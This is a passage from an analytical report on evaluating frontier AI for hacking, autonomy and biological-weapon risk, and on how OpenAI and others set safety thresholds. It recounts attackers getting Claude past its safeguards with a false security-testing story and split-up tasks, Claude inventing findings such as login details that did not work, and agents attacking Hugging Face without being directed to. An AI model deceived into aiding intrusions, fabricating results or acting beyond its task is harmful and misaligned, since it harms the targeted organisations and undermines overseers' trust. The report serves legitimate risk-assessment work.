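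The models found serious mistakes in the set-up that AISI hadn't known about. The most striking result was a chain of five independent steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. One model found it for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the underlying mistake.

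An autonomous agent and a security researcher working with a model both found that mistake, so the model didn't need an expert's help. AISI had less success when it simply asked models to review its source code. This produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting through them took experienced engineers a lot of time. Counting the flaws a model reports would therefore exaggerate the danger.

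In the exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. But the exercise didn't test whether a response team could have stopped the agent in time.

AISI knows much more about AI-assisted hacking than most organisations, yet its own platform had a security flaw that a model could find for £150. This supports the NCSC's view that some real networks are vulnerable. But the attacker started with a researcher's access, so the result is little evidence of how easily one could break in from outside.

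### The GTG-1002 campaign

Real attackers were already using AI agents in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, calls the link to China "likely".

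The attackers persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude explored the networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the attackers. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as starting an attack or using stolen login details.

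Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator accounted for at most 14% of their combined time.

If "a handful" means four or five, the attackers got into about 15% of their targets. At the time, no model had finished The Last Ones by itself, and the first one did so seven months later. The real targets may have been easier, or those few minutes of human judgement may have helped a lot. Either way, a model that failed to complete a range by itself could still be useful to attackers.

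There are good reasons to be cautious about the details. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records, so outsiders can't easily check its account. It could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it's hard to know how much work they did elsewhere. Anthropic also sells AI, and it presents the incident as a reason for defenders to use more of it.

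On the other hand, some of the account is embarrassing for Anthropic. The attackers used a false story to get past Claude's training. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report is fairly convincing evidence that attackers delegated much of an operation to a model, but the 80% to 90% figure is much less certain.

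### A skilled person with a model

A little expert help can make a large difference to a long attack. If a model passes each of ten stages 80% of the time, it finishes 11% of its attempts by itself. If an expert rescues half of the failures, the model passes each stage 90% of the time and finishes 35% of its attempts. An expert can also recognise an invented finding before the model wastes hours on it.

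Hacking competitions provide some evidence about how people work with models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 chat messages between participants and an AI assistant.

Many teams had planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Whether this helped depended strongly on their expertise, partly because experts gave more detailed technical instructions.

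A larger competition, NeuroGrid, had 36 challenges and lasted three days. About 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Reports conflict on who benefited most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage in solve rates was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams registered as either AI-assisted or human-only, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

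Expert help probably matters less for completing a test as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, so an expert could not have raised its success rate. An expert might still have made the model faster, or helped it on a network that people were monitoring.

### From access to damage

A successful test can also overstate the damage a model would do. Mathur quotes AISI's list of remaining barriers: a real attacker has to deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. The attacker then has to turn that access into money, useful secrets or disruption.

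This last stage can become a bottleneck. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report about hackers who launched more AI-assisted attacks than they could handle. When one American company tried to give in to their demands, the hackers told it to wait until they had capacity.

Successful attacks also vary widely in the harm they do. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was followed by days of disruption to some online services, but according to TechRadar, no personal data appears to have been compromised. Agents can also break into a company without anyone directing them, as they did at Hugging Face. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though that number doesn't show how many suffered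 serious harm.

Many attackers don't need the strongest models. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarises reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC, which describe agents that scan exposed systems and try login details, sometimes within minutes. Many of these attacks still succeed through basic security gaps. Where organisations have such gaps, a more skilful model may add less harm than a cheap one that lets attackers try many more targets.

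Defenders can use the same models, and RAND notes that tests of attack alone leave this out. Two British government pilots have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But TechRadar suggests that organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI threats caused a series of outages in November 2026, which affected banks and American air traffic control. If so, AI's hacking ability can cause disruption even when no attack succeeds.

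### Measurements that would connect a score to harm

For one group of attackers, the expected loss in a year, H, is roughly

$$H = N \times a \times s \times u \times L$$

Here N is the number of attempts, a is the chance of getting into the network, s is the chance of completing the attack from there if nobody intervenes, u is the chance that defenders fail to stop it, and L is the average loss from a successful attack. The harm a model adds is H with the model minus H without it.

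AISI's ranges mainly estimate s, and only for particular networks. In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts, with a 5% chance of getting in, a 20% chance of escaping the defenders and an average loss of £500,000 per successful attack. If the model has a perfect score once inside, ten attacks succeed and losses total £5 million. If its score is 50%, losses fall to £2.5 million. If the score stays perfect but cheaper attacks lead to ten times as many attempts, losses rise to £50 million.

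AISI's next version of Zero Energy will help measure a, because some runs will start outside the network. Measuring u requires ranges with working security teams, where testers record how long the teams take to notice and remove the model.

Testers could find out how s varies between real companies by running agents, with permission, on copies of a random sample of company networks. If an agent took over 20 of 100 networks, the 95% interval for the share it could take over would be about 13% to 29%. The tokens might cost little, judging by AISI's exercise on its own platform, but building the copies and checking the results would take a lot of skilled work. Companies that volunteered might also be better defended than average.

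New uplift trials could measure how much agents change each of these chances for novices and experts. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard benchmarks for such trials, focused on the bottleneck tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

Estimating N and L requires records of real attacks. AI developers can see some of the attempts, while victims know more about the losses, so someone has to combine their records. Aguirre and colleagues want developers and security teams to build a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. In October 2026, the British government was still considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned that the rules might apply only to operators of essential services and leave out AI companies. Such rules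 would improve information about losses but reveal much less about how often people try to use a model for an attack and fail.

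## How do tests for chemical and biological weapons differ?

In a cyber range, a model carries out a real attack on a fictional company. Nobody can run an equivalent test for a chemical or biological weapon. Making one takes physical work with dangerous materials, which a language model can't do by itself, and a successful test would produce a real weapon.

Testers use indirect tests. They ask models questions, grade the plans that models write, have experts probe a model in long conversations, and compare how well people do harmless tasks with and without a model. Each test covers only part of what an attacker would need. Much more of the published work is about biology than chemistry.

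### Questions that experts find hard

AISI has two private sets of knowledge questions, one for chemistry and one for biology. Each contains more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs in relative terms, or roughly 61%.

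Troubleshooting questions, which ask why an experiment went wrong or how to fix it, are closer to laboratory work. On AISI's biology version, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. AISI also has questions with photographs, written the way a confused beginner might ask them. Models first beat the experts on those in mid-2025.

The non-profit SecureBio runs the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used troubleshooting test with 322 questions. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The experts averaged 22% on the parts they attempted, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

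Developers used to take reassurance from tests like these, since a model that knew less than an expert seemed unlikely to add much danger. METR (2026) points out that this argument stopped holding once models knew more than experts. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that many benchmark tasks are now too easy to give useful information, although recent models have improved on the difficult ones thought most relevant to real risks.

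Real laboratory results are also messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI is concerned that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations that biologists deal with every day.

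### Plans, digital tasks and conversations

AISI also asks models to write protocols, step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two language models grade each protocol for feasibility on a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 means something essential is missing. To check the grading, AISI had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

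Grading a plan is much harder than checking a flag. A plan can be almost entirely correct and still fail because of one mistake, so the score depends on whether the grader notices it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests plans for molecular cloning, a routine way of assembling and copying DNA. GPT-6 Astra passed only 27.0% of the time when it had to develop a full protocol. Most of its failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch.

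With ten attempts per task, Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once. Extra attempts are less useful here than in hacking, because a beginner with ten plausible protocols may not be able to tell which is right without trying them in a laboratory.

In some biology tests, the model acts as an agent. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks, including designing DNA and writing code for a laboratory robot, and GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on them. On a second set of agent tasks, about designing proteins with specialised software, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. OpenAI had switched off the external content filter, but the model's training still made it refuse.

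Refusals distort other results too. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If refusals are excluded, its score therefore covers only a small and probably unrepresentative set of questions. Some of GPT-5.5's refusals also contained part of the answer.

SecureBio had three PhD biologists red-team GPT-5.5 in conversations totaling about 22 hours. They judged its reasoning impressively nuanced, and in one case it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. They thought it would be less helpful to novices because it tended to withhold practical details, but that it might still help experienced people choose a research direction. Conversations like these can reveal abilities that no question set was designed to find, but they produce opinions rather than scores, and three other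 biologists might have judged the model differently.

### What happened when novices tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

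The study gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts. They received no protocols, and their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI. The people assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

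The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did this (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for AI's effect is wide, from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So it can't rule out a moderate effect, though it probably would have detected a very large one.

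The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 stages, the AI group did better at 21 of them. RAND's trial with novice hackers found something similar, with AI helping most at the start.

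Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 42% would succeed with AI, with an interval from 22% to 79%. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the method after the trial, having seen how few people had finished.

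### How experts can lose to models that barely help novices

These results seem hard to reconcile with AISI's, since models of roughly the same generation were outscoring PhDs on written tests. Part of the explanation is that a novice has to get the knowledge out of the model. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while recent models alone scored 55% to 61%. (SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.5 is a little lower, so the scoring or the choice of questions may have differed.) The novices may have used older models, but they still seem to have failed to draw out much of the models' knowledge. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust.

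Even so, AI helped novices a great deal when the work was digital. The 28% comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours, according to Scale AI, whose researchers helped run the study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AISI also found that AI multiplied the odds of a non-expert writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus by 4.7, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The effects are therefore large on written tasks but much smaller, or at least much harder to detect, when people have to carry out the work.

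The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and find hard to put into words. The trial gives this some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers very different skills. They say people can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, while diagnosing a new kind of failure can take years of experience. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder.

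The models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA task using participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, a purely computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and 12 succeeded.

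This makes the physical work look easier. The 12 people who succeeded were 21% of all 56 participants, but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly may also have been the most careful at the bench. But it shows that poor lab technique wasn't the only problem. A model can do well on a large set of questions and still get one decision wrong that ruins all the work after it.

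Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. As a rough estimate, if all of them had started with the right pieces and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12, though they would still have had to produce the virus.

No published trial of comparable size seems to have tested this with 2026 models. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between amount of use and success at growing cells. Neither finding shows much about whether heavier use causes success, because people choose how much to use a model, and the keenest participants may use it more and also work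 harder.

Laboratory trials are slow to repeat. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting the quicker tests correctly. It also wants trials with experts, who might use AI to design something new. Those would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no ready-made way to score original and potentially dangerous research.

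### The domains side by side

| | Cyber | Autonomy | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers observe | An agent attacking a simulated network or real software | An agent doing software, replication or research tasks | Answers, plans and digital designs, and sometimes people doing harmless laboratory work |
| How they verify success | A flag, or a check that the agent controls the machine | Mostly a scoring program, with human judges for open-ended research | Marking schemes and expert judgement, or physical measurements in a laboratory trial |
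| Human baseline | Mostly the time an expert would need | The time a skilled person needs, or an expert's score | Experts' scores on the same questions, or novices with only the internet |
| Distance from test to harm | Short for weakly defended systems, longer where defenders respond | Long for replication, shorter for research inside an AI company | Long, because the attacker still needs materials, laboratory work and a way to cause harm |
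| Usual actor | A person directing an agent, or the agent itself | The model itself, or a company automating its research | A person or group using the model as an adviser |
| Hazard of running the test | The agent may attack real systems | The agent may escape or misuse its access | The test may spread dangerous knowledge or need risky materials |

Whether a person or a model does the work makes a large difference to what testers can learn. RAND could repeat its novice hacking challenges with agents instead of novices, but nobody can repeat Hong's trial without people unless they have a laboratory that a model can run by itself. As long as people have to do the physical work, the results will depend on them as well as on the model.

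The hazards also lead to different kinds of secrecy. Designers can keep a cyber test private to prevent contamination and often publish it once it is out of date, but dangerous biological knowledge doesn't go out of date in the same way. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and Scale AI says the study of digital uplift avoided laboratory work partly to limit potential harm. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to check whether a question or a marking scheme is any good.

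### Comparing percentages

Scores on hacking and virology tests don't show which subject a model is better at, because the people who write each test decide how hard it is. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert hacking tasks and 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet the lower score beat every expert who took the virology test. There is no matching expert score for the 71.4%, because AISI mostly describes human performance on its hacking tasks by the time they take.

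Astra's results are even further apart, with a 100% success rate on Zero Energy and 27.0% on cloning protocols. The first figure measures completed break-ins on one simulated network. The second measures written plans, and even if they were all perfect, someone would still have to do all the laboratory work.

Percentages can also measure different things. A hacking score is usually the share of attempts that succeed, but the 5.2% in Hong's trial is the share of people who had finished after eight weeks with unlimited attempts. At a 5.2% success rate, 50 independent tries have a 93% chance of at least one success. Fifty runs of a hacking task might cost $500, at AISI's average of about $10 each, while testing 50 novices in a laboratory would take up to 7,800 hours of their time in total.

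AISI's 4.7 multiplies the odds of success, while Hong's 1.4 multiplies the probability. If 30% of people succeed without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the rate to 67%, which is only 2.2 times as high. AI still appears to help more with writing a protocol than with carrying one out, but comparing 4.7 directly with 1.4 overstates the difference.

Percentages are most useful for comparing models on the same test, or people with and without AI in the same trial. Between domains, it makes more sense to compare what each result rules out. If a model takes over a network in a cyber range, testers can no longer claim that it can't do so under those conditions. Beating virologists on a set of questions rules out the claim that the model knows too little to help, but testers still have to find out whether anyone could use that help to make something dangerous.

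## How do safety frameworks rate the domains side by side?

Developers use safety frameworks to decide how to respond to their test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and applies both to three domains. High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means that it could create a kind of threat with no real precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A break-in at one company would rarely come close to that, so the cyber thresholds mostly concern large-scale attacks or attacks on very important systems.

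| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person when connected to equipment |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
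| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

High means quite different things in the three rows, so a High rating in two domains doesn't mean a model is equally dangerous in both. In biology, High is about uplift, so the natural experiment is a trial with novices. In cyber, it's about what the model can automate, so testers can run the model by itself. In self-improvement, it's about the model's effect on one company's staff, which even AI companies find hard to measure.

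These definitions also leave gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, points out that the cyber threshold requires automation, but a model might make human hackers much more effective before it could automate anything. Such a model could add a lot of harm while staying below High. The biology threshold doesn't specify how many novices the model has to help, and the post notes that it could be 0.01% or 100%. If it's 0.01%, a trial would need about 30,000 novices to have a 95% chance of seeing even one succeed, and the largest laboratory trial so far had 153.

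The Critical threshold for self-improvement is numerical and requires a fivefold speedup. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster step can speed up a whole project, shows how demanding this is. AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work, measured by how long it used to take, even if it did its share instantly. If it did its share ten times faster than before, it would have to take over 89%.

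The consequences of a High rating also differ by domain. A High rating in biology or cyber requires protection against misuse before OpenAI releases the model. In cyber, OpenAI must also guard against misalignment, where the model acts against its developers' intentions, before using the model widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. A Critical rating in any domain requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

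### Other ways of dividing the risks

Other developers have set their thresholds differently. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyber attacks, which it listed as an ability that needed further investigation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a cyber threshold based on how much a model helps attackers, which makes it more like OpenAI's biology threshold than OpenAI's cyber threshold. Under those versions, the three companies could have described the cyber risk in three different ways even if their models and test results were identical.

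The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It lets developers set their own levels for each. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit the Code and a Californian law on AI transparency. The document has sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation, though neither is a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The categories OpenAI uses to decide what to release therefore differ somewhat from those it uses to explain its practices to regulators.

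### From "model autonomy" to "AI self-improvement"

The first version of OpenAI's rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a single category for autonomy, called "model autonomy". In April 2025, OpenAI divided it into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with the thresholds above. The other two became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't rate as High or Critical. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions, such as a cyber attack, without a person directing it. The other is autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources.

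OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI argued that self-improvement poses a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration of AI that would be hard to follow, and that it needs different tests from long-range autonomy and replication. It thought the threat models for those two weren't yet mature enough for tracking.

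Sorting the tests this way was reasonable, because speeding up training code has little to do with keeping itself running on a rented server, and one "autonomy" score for both would have been hard to interpret. But it left two of the three abilities without a threshold. If a model did well on replication tests, OpenAI's listed response is to make replication a tracked category, which means OpenAI would write the threshold after seeing the ability.

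The definition of replication also excludes models that rely on abilities from the tracked categories, so a model that got its computers by breaking into them would fall under cyber instead.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the old version covered in only one sentence. Its main complaints are that the proposed safeguards against such models are inadequate and that OpenAI doesn't specify how much assurance they must provide. It also notes that only a cyber rating clearly triggers these safeguards, since OpenAI describes them as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. The post tentatively favors having self-improvement trigger them as well. This seems right, because a model that does an engineer's work on the next model has many chances to do unnoticed damage, whether or not it is good at hacking.

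During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which also weakens the argument that long-range autonomy is too immature to track. Nobody had directed the agents to attack the company, and they continued the attack through many steps. The harm was far below OpenAI's definition of severe, so the incident doesn't settle whether autonomy should be tracked, but it's now hard to say that there is no plausible route to severe harm.

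### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests, each of which has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has reached the level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by experts or outsiders. It weighs all the evidence and doesn't have to follow the scores. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

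On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of internal tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model.

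"Cannot rule out" means only that the tests no longer show the model to be safe, which happens easily once a model gets near-perfect scores. "Meets" is a stronger claim, for which OpenAI needed evidence that Astra could do what the threshold describes.

The strongest evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's own experts gave Astra two widely used and well-protected targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

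After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran code on the computer. The experts then found that the browser build it had tested lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown vulnerabilities.

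This is much more convincing than a 100% score on ExploitBench, which contamination may have inflated. The experts intervened once, by spotting the missing protections, but a determined attacker could probably have done the same by trying the attack on the real browser.

The first version of Critical requires zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Two expert-led attacks aren't many, though other tests add to them, including the zero-days Irregular reported in database, browser and phone software. OpenAI doesn't specify which of the two versions of Critical Astra meets. Its plain-language summary, that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", resembles the first version but omits the condition about severity levels. It's also debatable whether a browser counts as a critical system, since most organisations depend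 on browsers but attacking one is different from attacking a power grid.

Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, but this is limited evidence that such targets are safe. OpenAI reports that Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges. If those seven were a random sample of similar targets, Astra's true success rate could still be as high as 35%.

The two findings are compatible because the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, not all. The OpenAI framework makes this less clear by describing the associated danger as exploits for "all software". Irregular's result is good evidence that Astra can't exploit all software, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short of the "many" in the threshold.

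The rating still seems right, mainly because rating Astra too low would have been a worse mistake than rating it too high. If OpenAI rated it too high, it delayed a product and restricted some legitimate security work, but too low a rating could have let people use the model against systems that everyone relies on. AISI's later results on Zero Energy, where Astra took over a simulated company after being given only a goal, also support the second version of the threshold, although the models had a head start and no defenders were watching.

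### Rules written during the decision

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't. On 18 August, after the warning about Astra but before the final rating, the company announced a rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Most of the existing framework dated from 2023, and OpenAI no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building. No new version seems to have appeared by December 2026, and OpenAI was still using the labels High and Critical in November.

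OpenAI had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was already developing one. It paused one kind of training for about two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but continued smaller work under stricter controls. This is roughly what the framework requires, since the company stopped some development until it had safeguards it considered sufficient. But OpenAI set the standard and judged whether it had met it within the same few weeks. The public has only a summary of the internal report that the company's leaders relied on.

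A rating can require safeguards that use more computing. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. In any system where measured ability determines the safeguards, a measurement that is too low will make the safeguards too weak, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong.

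*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised a related objection a year earlier. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but a threshold is meant to show that a model can't do something. The post suggests adding a safety buffer, an allowance for what better elicitation might reveal. With a buffer of ten percentage points, for example, a model that scored 45% against a threshold of 50% would count as crossing it. The "cannot rule out" announcement worked a bit like a buffer, because OpenAI began to act before it was sure.

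OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes another change, a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and a second before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and frontier training has no live internet access. These measures address a gap, since most of the framework's High-level safeguards apply when a company deploys a model, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

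The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If open-weight models with Astra's hacking ability appear in 2027, as Britain's cyber-defence agency expects, Astra's ability would still be rated Critical, but under this clause the rating might require weaker safeguards.

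### The same model in biology and AI research

Astra's ratings in the other two domains were lower. In biology, OpenAI kept the safeguards it uses for High models and was only beginning to prepare for Critical. The scores below are from its biology tests. Where there are two figures, the higher one counts refusals as correct answers. Where OpenAI tested both Astra and a version trained not to refuse, the Critical rows show the better result.

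| Biology test | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about published laboratory procedures | High | 54% | 41% or 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | High | 80% | 63% or 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | High | 36.4% | 48% or 63% |
| Predicting how variants of a gene-therapy virus package | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
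| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra clearly passed only one of the three High tests. On the multiple-choice test, it answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused or didn't fully answer another 16. Its real ability could be on either side of the threshold. On these scores alone, High would be a close call, but OpenAI also considers other evidence and had already treated Astra's predecessor as High.

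Astra did not reach any of the four Critical thresholds. OpenAI chose three of the four tests recently and describes their thresholds as preliminary, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are also indirect, since none requires the model to design anything dangerous, and the experiments behind them used harmless or disabled viruses, or no virus at all.

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on the gene-therapy task, at 0.528 and 0.529, and Astra scored only 0.02 higher on the coronavirus task. In hacking, OpenAI's rating rose from High for Sol to Critical for Astra. Ability can therefore rise sharply in one domain while barely changing in another, at least on these tests.

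OpenAI's most direct test of AI research ability uses 41 bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), below the indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement, but the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did not (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). The table puts their ratings beside the earlier ones. The self-improvement entry for GPT-6 Astra is inferred from its test score and from OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released at High.

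| Model | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

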